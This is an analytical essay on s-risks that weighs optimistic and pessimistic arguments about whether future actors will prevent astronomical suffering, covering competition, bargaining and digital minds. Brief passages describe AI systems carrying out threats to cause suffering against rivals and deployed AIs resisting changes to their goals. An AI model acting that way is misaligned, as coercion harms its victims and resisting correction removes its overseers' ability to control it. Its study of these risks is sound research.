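Nobody can yet tell whether s-risks as a whole will attract many more people later, as AI safety did. AI safety grew partly because AI products became hard to ignore, and because people who feared for their own lives had a motive to help. An s-risk might give no such warning. If the victims are digital minds that can't communicate, people could cause their suffering for years without noticing, and those best placed to stop it might be profiting from it. Other s-risks, such as a war in which AI systems threaten to torture prisoners,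 would be obvious and would frighten almost everyone. How much help each s-risk attracts will therefore depend on who cares about the victims and how long they have to act.

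## Reasons to expect future actors to prevent suffering

Most people would rather that nobody suffered, but few do much about it. Optimists think this mild concern will prevent much more suffering in the future, because people will be rich and capable enough to act on it while giving up almost nothing. If so, s-risks may get far more effort later than they get today, or may take far less effort to prevent.

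### The optimistic argument

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a short version. Its author had expected the future to be bad until an anonymous effective altruist changed his mind over lunch in 2014. The reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Nearly everyone would prefer less suffering, other things being equal.
2. People cause most suffering as a by-product of getting something else they want.
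3. Richer and more capable people can get the same thing without the suffering.
4. Even weak concern will therefore be enough to prevent most of it.

On this view, people are lazy rather than evil. They pick the easiest solution, so whether they cause suffering depends on whether that solution involves it. Farmers who once beat tired mules now drive trucks, which do the job better and feel nothing. By the same reasoning, robots will probably replace forced labour on cocoa farms, because harvesting cocoa doesn't require a conscious worker. Where the cruel option is still slightly cheaper, mild concern might be enough to make people reject it. Some people already pay extra for slave-free chocolate, and no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with slave labour.

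In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz generalize this idea by comparing what future agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The two could be parallel (both want the same things), orthogonal (each is indifferent to what the other values) or anti-parallel (one values exactly what the other hates). Because so many preferences are possible, a random change is far more likely to produce different ones than opposite ones. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips would not be opposed to flourishing life. They conclude that humanity's spread through space would be good in expectation on most views that judge the future by its inhabitants' welfare, but not on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things.

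A future can be good on balance and still contain an s-risk, as in Althaus and Gloor's example with one unhappy being in ten billion. Even if the share of beings who suffer fell to a thousandth of today's, a billionfold increase in population would leave a million times as many suffering.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is optimistic in this comparative sense. He estimates that suffering and other bads deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as comparable goods. But he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, though he is "far from certain". These views are compatible with expecting an enormous amount of suffering.

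### Weak points in the premises

The first premise is true of most people, but it is weak evidence of how much they will give up to prevent suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that societies have rules against hurting others but not against helping them, which suggests that kind preferences outweigh cruel ones. However, those rules protect only some beings, as factory farming shows. People also have other ideals, and someone who loves wild nature might want to spread it to other planets despite the suffering of the animals there. A commenter on the forum post raised this worry, but guessed that people who thought it through would give up conservation rather than their objection to suffering. They would still have to think it through before anyone sent animals to other planets.

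A more serious exception to the second premise is cruelty that serves its purpose only if the victim suffers. One commenter on *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* objected that history is full of unnecessary cruelty, such as torture for religious reasons. The author replied that a desire for power explains such cases better than a desire to cause suffering for its own sake. That may be right, but someone who tortures prisoners to frighten a population still needs them to suffer, so no painless substitute would work. The same is true of threats and some punishments. Better technology also makes these easier to carry out.

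Commenters on the post suggested several ways in which efficient solutions might still cause suffering as an ordinary by-product. A player who wants realistic characters in a historical game might find it easiest to simulate conscious ones. Learning may depend on something like suffering. The first AI with human-level abilities could be a copy of a human brain, which would be able to suffer from the start, though its makers could perhaps edit the suffering out.

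How much future minds suffer depends largely on whether people design them from scratch or copy existing ones. A fatal injury hurts an animal's chances of reproducing more than any single meal helps them, so natural selection may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that a designed mind needn't have this asymmetry, and they think designers could avoid most suffering while keeping most of the productivity. That seems plausible, but nobody knows yet how such minds would work, and a company in a hurry might copy an animal brain because it already works.

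Even when a painless solution is available, somebody has to want it. Another reader thought the post had the order of events backwards, because people who cared about animals started the work on cultured meat, and changing moral views did more than industrialisation to end slavery in the United States. If that is right, technology made it easier to act on moral concern but didn't replace it.

Weak concern also has to affect what markets and governments do. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, thinks humane values have only mild control over the world now, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that today's institutions often produce results that few individuals want, but they expect future people to have better tools for settling disagreements and getting what they want.

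Future people could make up for these weaknesses in several ways. They might care much more than we do, a minority who care might pay everyone else to prevent suffering, or prevention might require so few resources that mild concern is enough. These routes have quite different implications for the effort we should expect.

### Moral views might converge

Future people will probably know more than we do and have far more time to think. They might even have machines that let them learn what another being's experiences are like. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if future people care about moral reflection, their preferences are more likely to align with what we would want after reflection than to oppose it.

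The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further in *Why might the future be good* (2013). He expected people's long-term values to support reflection and to end up fairly similar. He thought a future shaped by a mixture of those values would be worse by his own standards than one shaped by his values alone, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He also argued that people who care about the distant future will gain influence over time, because they save more and plan further ahead.

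When a commenter pressed him, Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance that we would handle this well was above 50%, but not as high as 90%. *Should we expect the future to be good* raises doubts about both parts of his case, since people with our values may not gain disproportionate influence, and even if they do, they may not make the future go well.

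Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives several reasons to doubt that moral convergence is likely. People with different values now agree that things like health and wealth are important, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people's disagreements will matter more. People also have reasons to conform now, since they can lose friends and trading partners if they hold unusual moral views.

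Superintelligent advisers might not change this. People could choose advisers who share their starting assumptions, as politicians do, or ignore the advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner first. Even so, you might not do what that wiser version of you recommends.

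Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing seems to make people with different starting points reach the same conclusions.

These doubts count less against optimism about s-risks than against the claim they address. The Forethought essay is about whether people would agree closely enough to reach a "mostly-great" future, which means getting at least half the value of the best feasible one. Much less agreement would be enough to prevent extreme suffering. Someone who wants a universe full of bliss and someone who wants one full of satisfied preferences would create very different beings, but neither would want them to be in agony. The harder disagreements are about which beings can suffer at all, and how much suffering is acceptable for the sake of other goods.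 Everyone could agree that agony is bad and still leave a simulated mind in agony because they believed it felt nothing.

Convergence would bring more future effort than any other route, since society as a whole would aim to prevent s-risks. Most research done today for late deadlines would then add little. But we would have to be very confident of convergence to dismiss such work. In the earlier comparison of causes A and B, a 10% chance that nobody else would work on A made a unit of work on A about twice as valuable as one on B. Someone who was 90% sure of convergence could therefore still have good reason to work on s-risks now, if the formula holds for such a small field. Convergence would also have to come before the deadline, and before anyone locked in worse values.

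### A concerned minority might bargain

Christiano thought altruists would be responsible for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. That is easier to believe about creating happiness than about preventing suffering, because altruists can fill their own 1% with happy beings without anyone else's cooperation. To prevent suffering in the other 99%, they need to change what its owners do.

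A minority who cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls only a tiny part of the world's wealth but could buy most of the coins, because most owners would rather have the money. The Forethought essay treats trade of this kind as the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if people don't end up there by default.

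For example, suppose the minority owns 1% of all resources, activities that make digital minds suffer use 40%, and painless versions of these activities cost 0.5% more. The minority could afford the extra cost, which would be 0.2% of all resources, or a fifth of what it owns. If the painless versions cost 5% more, the extra cost would be 2% of all resources, twice what the minority owns.

Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by finding them, keeping transaction costs low and enforcing contracts. But the minority has to keep some power. If a few people control everything, perhaps none of them will care about suffering. Under majority rule, the majority could ban whatever the minority wanted to buy. Trade also works less well when the other side keeps wanting more, because someone who values a thousandth galaxy as much as the first will want a lot in return for giving one up.

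Paying to prevent suffering can also encourage people to cause or threaten it. One of the essay's examples of a trade made for moral reasons is buying a caged bird to set it free. That helps the bird, but a trapper who learns that people will pay for this has a reason to catch more. Owners of digital minds might likewise threaten to make them suffer because somebody would pay to prevent it.

Threats like those between the two rival AIs described earlier are the main reason Moorhouse and MacAskill are cautious about bargaining. The side that cares about suffering loses whether it gives in or refuses. Those who care most about others may be the least willing to make threats, so extortion could take most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a legal system which reliably prevented such threats would not obviously be stable or acceptable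 to everyone.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less worried, because carrying out threats is bad for everyone and so should use few resources. But if a civilisation could support 10^35 minds and used even a millionth of its resources to carry out threats, there could be 10^29 victims, ten thousand times as many as in Althaus and Gloor's s-risk. Carried-out threats might also produce far more suffering per unit of resources than activities that cause suffering as a by-product, because the people responsible would be trying to cause it.

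If bargaining is the main route, the expected future effort on s-risks consists largely of what the minority who care about them can pay for. That depends on how many such people there are and what they own, so recruiting more of them now could have a lasting effect. Ways of preventing threats would also have to exist before threats became common, and later altruists might start this work too late even if they had plenty of money for it. Forethought advises trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if that means giving up a lot.

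### Prevention might become very cheap

The remaining route requires the least of future people, who would only need to make a tiny sacrifice, without changing their values or striking bargains. One economic reason to expect this is that people's wants for themselves tend to be satisfied sooner than their wants for the world. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, while saving a second child does as much good as saving the first. As people get richer, even those with weak altruistic preferences should therefore spend a growing share of their money on others.

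There isn't much sign of this among today's rich. According to the Forethought essay, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. Some wants also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. Giving 6% would still be plenty if all of it went towards preventing suffering and a painless world cost only 1% more, but most of it would go to other causes.

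Greater wealth doesn't by itself lower the proportional cost of preventing suffering. Suppose a painless digital worker costs 1% more than one that suffers. A civilisation with a billion times as many workers would be richer, but it would also face a billion times the extra cost. The workers' owners would still have to pay 1% more, and a firm with strong competitors might refuse. Lowering that percentage requires better technology for making painless minds.

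Future actors also need to know which minds are suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past moral progress relied heavily on groups who could protest and strike on their own behalf. People could design digital minds that never complain, so even customers who would gladly pay 1% more to prevent suffering might not realise it was happening.

If painless minds turn out to be cheaper, the suffering never arises, even if anticipated effort on s-risks is zero. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, this lowers p, the probability that we will have to face the risk. It doesn't raise r, the total effort, because nobody has done any work. Treating it as extra effort too would count it twice.

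If painless minds cost slightly more than minds that can suffer, preventing suffering would take some effort, but perhaps not much. A small group could develop tests for suffering, publish the results and campaign for a standard. Whether to set up such a group now depends on whether others would do this work in time. Researchers who study AI welfare for its own sake may well do so. They have less reason to study threats to cause suffering, which could still be made even if painless minds were cheap.

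### Concern may be strongest where it is least needed

All three routes are more likely to succeed in futures that were going to be fairly humane anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz noticed this problem in a related argument, that we should keep humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. They found that this option is worth little, because descendants who would decide against settling space for moral reasons would probably also have settled it in a fairly humane way. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option.

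They illustrate this with made-up numbers. On a view that focuses on preventing bad things, space settlement by indifferent agents has a value of −100, and settlement by good agents −10. If both are equally likely, good agents would remove 10 of the 110 units of harm, or about 9%, by staying home.

The same pattern affects how we should count later work on s-risks. Take the two futures to be equally likely again, with 10 units of harm at stake in the caring one and 100 in the indifferent one. Suppose that total effort on s-risks will be 1,000 units in the caring future and 100 in the indifferent one. With logarithmic returns, the value of another unit of work is proportional to:

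½ × 10/1,000 + ½ × 100/100 = 0.505

About 99% of this value comes from the indifferent future. Averaging harm and effort separately would repeat the mistake from the two-puzzle example and give only 0.1.

So the optimistic argument matters mainly because it lowers the probability we should give to an indifferent future. If it raised our estimate of the chance of a caring future from 50% to 80%, the value of a unit of work would fall by almost 60%, from 0.505 to 0.208.

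A commenter on *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* drew a similar conclusion from a suffering-focused view. The commenter argued that if the future will be good automatically, there isn't much left to do, so we should concentrate on the scenarios in which it won't be. The author replied that people would still have to make sure there was a future at all. That is a good answer for someone who mainly wants happy lives to exist, but it doesn't help someone choosing between projects to reduce suffering.

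Present work also has to be of some use in an indifferent future. A report that tells people how to make painless minds achieves nothing if they don't care enough to read it. If only a tenth of our work had an effect there, the value in the example would fall from 0.505 to 0.055. Safeguards that developers build into early AI systems might do better than advice, because they could keep working after people stopped caring about their purpose.

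## Reasons to expect too little concern for suffering

The optimistic case depends on people's mild concern for suffering surviving into the far future. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jim Buhler argued that competition could erode it. It would be enough for people who worry about suffering to spread through space a little more slowly than people who don't, even if nobody became cruel.

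### How competition could remove concern

Buhler starts from the premise that some values encourage expansion more than others. Almost any goal gives people a reason to gather resources, but the strength of that reason varies. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), an earlier post in the same series, he gives the example that settlers who value expansion for its own sake will probably take more territory than settlers who dislike polluting space.

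He then argues that concern for suffering is an unusually heavy burden. A group that only wants to create happy lives can expand as fast as possible. If it also wants to avoid suffering, it has to do three things that an indifferent group can skip: find out whether its digital workers can suffer, prepare for conflicts that might end in cruelty, and perhaps ask whether it should settle space at all.

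The argument also holds only if expansion is competitive. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) modelled a wave of colonists hindered only by nature and each other. He assumed that after a million years technology no longer improves much and is almost equally available to everyone, so a cautious group couldn't count on better machines to make up for lost time. Ten years earlier, he suggested that where nobody owns the territory ahead, colonists at the leading edge will come to value whatever keeps them there.

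If these premises hold, the groups that end up with most of the resources will tend to care little about suffering. Buhler measures a group's handicap by its "disvalue penalty", which is how much bad the group would have to cause to create as much good as it can, with both judged by the group's own values.

Two hypothetical groups, the Gardeners and the Builders, could each create 1,000 units of happiness, but doing so at full speed would cause 100 units of suffering. The Gardeners think each unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, so their penalty is 100/1,000, or 10%. The Builders don't count suffering as bad, so their penalty is zero.

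The penalty gives the Gardeners a reason to be careful, but how far they fall behind depends on how much growth they give up to do so. Suppose both groups start with equal resources and the Builders' resources grow by 10% a century. The Gardeners could put a little into precautions every century and grow by 9.5% instead. Or they could stop growing for the first century while they work out what to do, and then grow as fast as the Builders.

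| Time since the start | Gardeners' share with continuing precautions | Gardeners' share after a single delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 39% | 48% |
| 50,000 years | 9% | 48% |
| 100,000 years | 1% | 48% |

(No real frontier could grow exponentially forever, because nothing travels faster than light.) A single delay hardly matters, but a small disadvantage that never ends is ruinous. Much of the disagreement about Buhler's argument is therefore about whether concern for suffering causes a single delay or a lasting disadvantage.

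Selection can act within a civilisation or between civilisations. Buhler thinks selection within a civilisation would be much stronger, because values have far more room to change while many groups compete. He also expects advanced AI to speed it up. When a reader asked why competition hadn't already eliminated concern for suffering, Buhler cited Hanson's idea that people in rich countries live in an unusual "Dream Time" in which they can value almost anything and still survive. He doesn't expect this to last once people compete to settle space, but he is very unsure how strong the selection would be.

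### Whether concerned groups could keep up

The Gardeners could expand first and worry about suffering later. Carl Shulman argued for this strategy in 2012, comparing colonists who want happy lives with "Locusts" who want only to spread. A self-replicating probe must already carry a huge amount of information, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end of the journey would add almost nothing to its load. If the instruction slowed the probe by a trillionth, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts after they had travelled 10 billion light-years.

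In an endless universe, even that difference would eventually let the Locusts surround everyone else. In ours, distant galaxies are receding so fast that probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years, and the race ends before such a small handicap matters. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large share, provided they first competed as hard as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, though patience should be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

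Buhler replies that people can postpone creating happiness more easily than preventing suffering. Those who want to prevent suffering need to prepare for a hostile civilisation before they meet it. If digital workers suffer while building the probes, that suffering can't be prevented afterwards. People who care about suffering also have more to lose if somebody corrupts their values along the way, so they have a reason to guard against this from the start. Many of them doubt that anyone should settle space, so they are unlikely to try to settle it as fast as possible.

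Some of these disadvantages seem to be temporary, like the Gardeners' single delay, rather than ongoing, like their precautions. Once a group has worked out a policy for dealing with threats, each probe can carry a copy with almost no extra effort. Probes can carry a design for a painless worker just as easily, if it is as productive as one that suffers. Concern for suffering becomes a lasting disadvantage only if the painless design is less productive. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared advanced technology to a mountain. If several paths lead to the summit, a group that rejects one can take another, but if the only path involves suffering, groups that refuse it will lose to those that don't.

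Two other factors weaken the selection. Probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so most of the suffering might arise after the race, when concerned groups would have time to prevent it. If propulsion improves enough for everyone to travel at nearly the speed of light, even very eager colonists can't get far ahead.

A commenter questioned whether demanding moral commitments are a handicap. Religious people devote a lot of effort to practices that don't seem designed for survival, yet the commenter believed (without citing a source) that they tend to be happier and healthier and to have more children. Buhler answered that religions would probably have spread less if their followers had worried more about the suffering of the people they were trying to convert, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Religious commitments can also help a group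 by making its members trust each other, a benefit that doesn't come from concern for beings outside the group, who can't give anything in return.

Another commenter borrowed the physicist David Deutsch's argument that a society can keep producing knowledge only if it tolerates criticism and corrects its errors. The commenter argued that such a society should also make moral progress and might outcompete a dogmatic one. This is a reason to expect successful civilisations to be good at science, but a society can be open to criticism from its members and still ignore beings who cannot criticise it.

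A single coordinated power could end this selection by fixing its values before competition changed them. Buhler accepts that this would leave only the weaker selection between civilisations. One commenter thought the pressure would be weak anyway, because strong selection requires many different agents competing over a long period, and the people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager to expand than average. Buhler replied that AI systems might stay under the control of several groups, so selection among their values would continue.

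But ending the competition early would only preserve the values of whoever held power at the time. That might be a ruler who doesn't care about suffering, or an AI with goals its makers never intended. A commenter expected the goals of such AIs to be spread more evenly across all possible goals than those of evolved creatures. That would undo some of the selection for expansion, but presumably few of those goals would include concern for suffering.

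Finally, concerned people could join the Builders and try to make them more careful. Buhler expects this to fail gradually, as members who hold the project back lose influence or have to leave, and only those who don't push very hard for caution remain. That seems likely if a rival is close behind. A project with a comfortable lead can be somewhat cautious without losing it, and replacing the careful members might set it back more than listening to them would.

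A bargain made before the race starts might work better than reform from inside. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue their plans for space in exchange for stronger safeguards. The safeguards would have to bind everyone; otherwise a group that ignored them would gain the same advantage as the Builders.

### What this selection would mean for later work

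Buhler concludes that s-risks, already neglected, may become more so. In the earlier example with a caring and an indifferent future, raising the chance of the indifferent future from 50% to 80% raises the value of a unit of work from 0.505 to 0.802. Buhler's argument applies only to s-risks that arise late enough for selection to have had time to work, so it has little bearing on a conflict between AI systems this century.

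Selection could also make some late s-risks less likely, because a threat to cause suffering is useless if nobody cares about suffering. When a commenter raised this point, Buhler distinguished three cases. If future agents are indifferent to suffering, conflicts should cause less of it, but suffering as a side effect remains just as much of a danger. If they still care a little, the effect on conflicts is unclear. If they come to value suffering, perhaps as a necessary part of life, every kind of late s-risk becomes more likely. Fewer threats would lower p, the probability that we will have to face the risk, which makes present work less valuable, while less concern would lower r, the total effort against the risk, which makes present work more valuable.

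Present work also has to survive the same competition. If a safeguard lowers its users' growth by half a percentage point every century, groups that drop it will replace groups that keep it, just as the Builders replaced the Gardeners. A safeguard that hardly slows growth could last, and so could one that every competitor has to adopt. For late s-risks, finding safeguards that slow growth less may therefore be more useful than persuading people to accept slower growth.

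### Factory farming and the abolition of slavery

Buhler's race hasn't started, so the closest evidence is how people have behaved as they became richer and more powerful.

Factory farming grew along with wealth and technology. In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay, Anthony DiGiovanni imagines someone a century earlier predicting that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause. That prediction would have been badly wrong. People became more concerned about animals in some ways, but their capacity to use animals grew faster.

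Total suffering can keep growing for a long time despite steady moral progress. If farmers halved the suffering per animal every 50 years while the number of animals doubled every 25, total suffering would still double every 50 years.

Factory farming also shows that indifference can do great harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that if future agents don't care about the beings they use as tools, the side effects on those beings will be random. In a forum discussion of DiGiovanni's essay *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”*, a reader objected that indifference to chickens has had consistently bad effects. Chickens suffer extreme confinement, disease, and chronic pain from selective breeding, and workers boil some of them alive. Producers choose cheap meat over the birds' welfare when the two conflict, as they often do.

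DiGiovanni finds it plausible that people will abolish factory farming or make it more humane, and that technology will remove the worst suffering we see today. But he worries that something similar will replace factory farming. Digital minds may be even harder for people to empathise with than chickens, although he says it may be too early to infer much from current attitudes.

The abolition of slavery is better evidence for optimism. European states used their growing power to build up the transatlantic slave trade, and some of the same societies later outlawed it. In the discussion of Buhler's post, one reader cited abolition and women's right to own property and hold office as signs that power and morality grow together. Another pointed out that moral concern has extended to more humans but to hardly any farmed animals. The first reader accepted that industrial civilisation has probably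 done more harm than good so far if animals count, but expected people to treat them better as this became cheaper.

The lesson to draw from abolition depends on why it happened. If moral argument was the main cause, concern might spread to any being that can suffer, given enough time. If machines and paid labour had made slavery less profitable, abolition mainly supports the hope that better technology will replace cruel methods. Another explanation, offered by the optimistic reader, is that moral progress consists of larger and larger groups of people learning to cooperate for mutual benefit. On that view, past moral progress gives little reason to expect good treatment of digital minds, who may have nothing to offer in return. Digital minds might also be unable to protest as enslaved people did.

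The abolition of slavery is most informative about victims who can make themselves heard. S-risks could involve such victims, but the largest populations in these scenarios often can't make themselves heard, and factory farming is the more informative precedent for them.

### What future agents might want after reflection

DiGiovanni finds it plausible that future agents will think about ethics under better conditions than ours, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected. That is a reason to trust their moral judgement more than ours, but he doesn't think it follows that the future will be good.

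One problem is that those who do the reflecting will descend from a long line of survivors. Evolution favours creatures that consider their lives worth living, and cultures that discourage having children tend to disappear. People may also reject a bleak moral view because they are afraid of seeming ungrateful. If these pressures continue, future agents could reflect carefully and still want to spread life without giving much weight to the suffering it involves. (Critics suspect the opposite bias in suffering-focused views, because nobody can properly imagine how much happiness a vast future might contain.)

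People can value wild animals' lives without being as concerned about their suffering. DiGiovanni expects strong resistance to changing nature for the animals' benefit, even from many ethical vegans. He then supposes a 0.0001% chance that people will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths. That one-in-a-million chance adds one Earth's worth of wildlife in expectation, enough to cancel the gain from ending all wild animal suffering on Earth. The probability is invented, but the calculation shows how even a very unlikely mistake could dominate the total.

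DiGiovanni also disputes Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of how much suffering our descendants might relieve elsewhere in the universe. They assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would share after reflection as on opposite goals. He thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, since some attempts to help would create more life and, with it, more extreme suffering. This change alone reverses their result, so that humanity would cause more suffering than it relieved. Both ratios are guesses. Tomasik similarly concludes that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it.

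Even if patient people gain influence, they won't necessarily care about suffering. DiGiovanni points out that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could be extremely patient, and so could a superintelligent sadist. Among people today, concern for the distant future does seem to go with altruism, and a purely selfish person has little reason to plan beyond one lifetime. But a dictator who could live for thousands of years would have a selfish reason to plan that far ahead.

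DiGiovanni admits that there is little evidence about how benevolent future beings will be. He also firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, and recommends working to improve the quality of the future instead. His critique is most convincing against the idea that reflection will automatically lead people to give suffering a high priority. It is less convincing against the modest hope that they will avoid suffering when they can do so without giving up anything else they want, because someone who wants to fill the universe with life could still prefer life without suffering.

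### Empathy for people in the future

Researchers can test how people today react to future suffering, though they can't test the values of people who don't exist yet. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) reports four experiments with 4,698 participants in total. In each experiment, some participants read about a person suffering now, others read about the same suffering in the future, and all rated their reaction from 1 to 9.

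The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Suffering described | Participants | How far in the future | Drop in empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken ankle | 399 | 25 years | 0.23 |
| Breathing trouble | 672 | 25 years | 0.28 |
| Respiratory illness, with a donation | 2,448 | 200 years | 0.34 |
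| Breathing trouble, with an exercise in imagination | 1,179 | 200 years | 0.40 |

In the first experiment, a woman called Mary breaks her ankle while jogging, in either 2022 or 2047. People felt less distressed about the later accident, but their estimates of her pain showed no statistically significant difference. The second experiment, in which Mary has trouble breathing, showed the same pattern. "They just don't care as much about future pain as present pain," Coleman told Nautilus, a science magazine. If that is right, philosophical arguments that future pain matters equally may not change much, because people already accept that it hurts as much.

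The second experiment also had a more hopeful result. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now deserve to have their lives valued equally with ours. Those who had just read about Mary suffering in the future averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.81 for those who had read about her suffering in the present. But when participants had to choose between treating three people now and 300 people in 50 years, they leaned towards the three, averaging 3.20 on a scale where 4 was neutral. Those who had read about Mary suffering in the future leaned that way less.

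In the third experiment, participants could give up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution, knowing that Coleman and DeSteno would carry out the choices of five people picked at random. People who read that the charity would help those alive today gave $10.50 on average, and people who read that it would help those living in 200 years gave $9.89, which is about 6% or 0.09 standard deviations less. Lower empathy statistically accounted for the whole difference. However, people rated their empathy after choosing how much to give, so some may have reported less because they had just given less.

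In the last experiment, a third group spent 30 seconds picturing Mary 200 years from now, including her face and the sounds she made. This raised their empathy to about the level of the group who read about the present. The 0.40 in the table comes from comparing people who read about the future without this exercise to the other two groups combined.

These experiments help explain why so few people work on s-risks now, but a 6% drop in donations is far too small to be the main reason. The experiments also don't show that future actors will care too little. Someone deciding in 2225 about suffering in 2225 would be in the same position as the participants who read about the present, and should feel more empathy than we do. If anything, this suggests that concern will rise as the suffering gets closer. That won't help if the suffering can only be prevented long before it starts, since everyone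 who could prevent it would also be looking at a distant future.

All the victims in these experiments were human, which is a serious limitation because most victims of s-risks may be animals or digital minds. Picturing a face and a voice restored people's empathy for Mary, but a digital mind may have neither. Coleman and DeSteno suggest that harm from technology that doesn't exist yet may be especially hard to imagine. Their participants were also American, and people from cultures that attach more importance to ancestors and descendants might respond differently.

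Present attitudes toward suffering are better evidence of future concern when the deadline for preventing an s-risk is near. If the deadline is 30 years away, many of the people who could prevent the s-risk are already adults, and their values probably won't change completely in that time. If it is thousands of years away, the decision will belong to people or machines whose values have passed through many generations of competition and reflection, so present attitudes tell us very little about them.

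## Which s-risks later actors could still prevent

Future people could care a great deal about suffering and still fail to prevent an s-risk. They also have to notice the problem, rank it above other uses of their time and money, have the power to stop it, and act before it is too late. If they had an 80% chance of meeting each of these four conditions, given that they had met the ones before it, they would prevent the harm about 41% of the time.

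Factory farming shows that people can fail to stop a harm even when they have no deadline. Most people know about it, and governments could end it in any year, but few voters rank ending it above cheap meat.

### How the kind of s-risk affects prevention

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018), an article for the Center for Reducing Suffering, divides s-risks by cause into agential, incidental and natural. The cause affects which condition is likely to fail.

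Other people will usually notice an agential s-risk, whether it comes from sadism, revenge or an attempt to win a war, but they can prevent it only if they have enough power to overcome whoever is responsible.

For incidental s-risks, the first two conditions are the doubtful ones, because the victims are easy to overlook and preventing their suffering costs money. Baumann suggests that this suffering could come from cheap production, and also from simulating minds to predict how others will behave or for violent entertainment.

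Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, so perhaps nobody will feel responsible for them. The suffering of wild animals on another planet counts as natural only if the animals got there without help. If humans spread them, for example by making the planet more like Earth, Baumann counts the suffering as incidental.

### Threats between powerful AI systems

When one AI system carries out a threat to create suffering because another refused to give in, both usually end up worse off than if they had agreed, so both have a reason to avoid this. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the well-studied causes of war between rational humans could also apply to AI systems.

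One such cause is that both sides expect to win. Suppose they both want resources worth 100, a fight would cost each side 10, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 60 by fighting and won't accept less in a deal, but no division of 100 gives both sides 60. Even if their forecasts were accurate, they might have different but reasonable ideas of a fair division.

Many people would work on this by default, because AI companies don't want their products to fight damaging battles and governments don't want wars to start by accident. However, companies racing to build the first general AI have little reason to pay for measures that only help in rare worst cases. Few of them would think about threats aimed specifically at altruists.

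Everyone would notice an open conflict between AI systems and want to stop it, but probably too late. The last chance to prevent it could pass when developers deploy systems with fixed ways of bargaining, perhaps years before any fight. After deployment, the systems may resist changes to their goals, because an AI generally evaluates a proposed change by the goals it already has. A fight between fast systems might also end before people could respond.

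Only people who act before deployment can influence how these systems learn to bargain. Companies that train their systems separately could end up with incompatible standards, so they would need to coordinate beforehand. Governments can also make agreements that will no longer be possible once they know who will be strongest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing to share the benefits of superintelligence whichever of them builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share. The same reasoning could support a ban on threats to cause suffering, since neither country yet knows which of them could make them.

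Some of the work can be left to later actors. For example, AI negotiators might one day examine both sides' secrets, find a deal, and then delete everything they had learned except its terms. That could remove the disagreement about who would win a conflict, provided both sides used the negotiators before making irreversible commitments.

### Digital minds made for economic use

A company might run billions of digital workers without knowing or caring whether they suffer, and competition could stop it from paying extra for ones that feel no pain. Baumann notes that animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that learning may be more efficient with some kind of negative signal.

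The first two conditions are clearly hard to meet here, because the workers may be unable to complain and their owners profit from them. Governments would have the power to intervene, but using it could be expensive. A country that protects digital minds might grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and then lower its standards to keep up.

By default, AI welfare researchers would look for signs of suffering. Companies might join them if customers began to worry. Animal advocates could also help, though most would have to learn a new subject first.

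People could stop the practice after it started, so there may be no single deadline. The problem would then be like Cotton-Barratt's fusion example, in which every year gained is worth something. A year might be worth a lot here, because if the number of suffering minds doubles every year, stopping a year sooner halves the total suffering. There would be a firm deadline only if the practice became locked in, for example by a world government that permanently treated digital minds as property and used loyal AI systems to enforce this.

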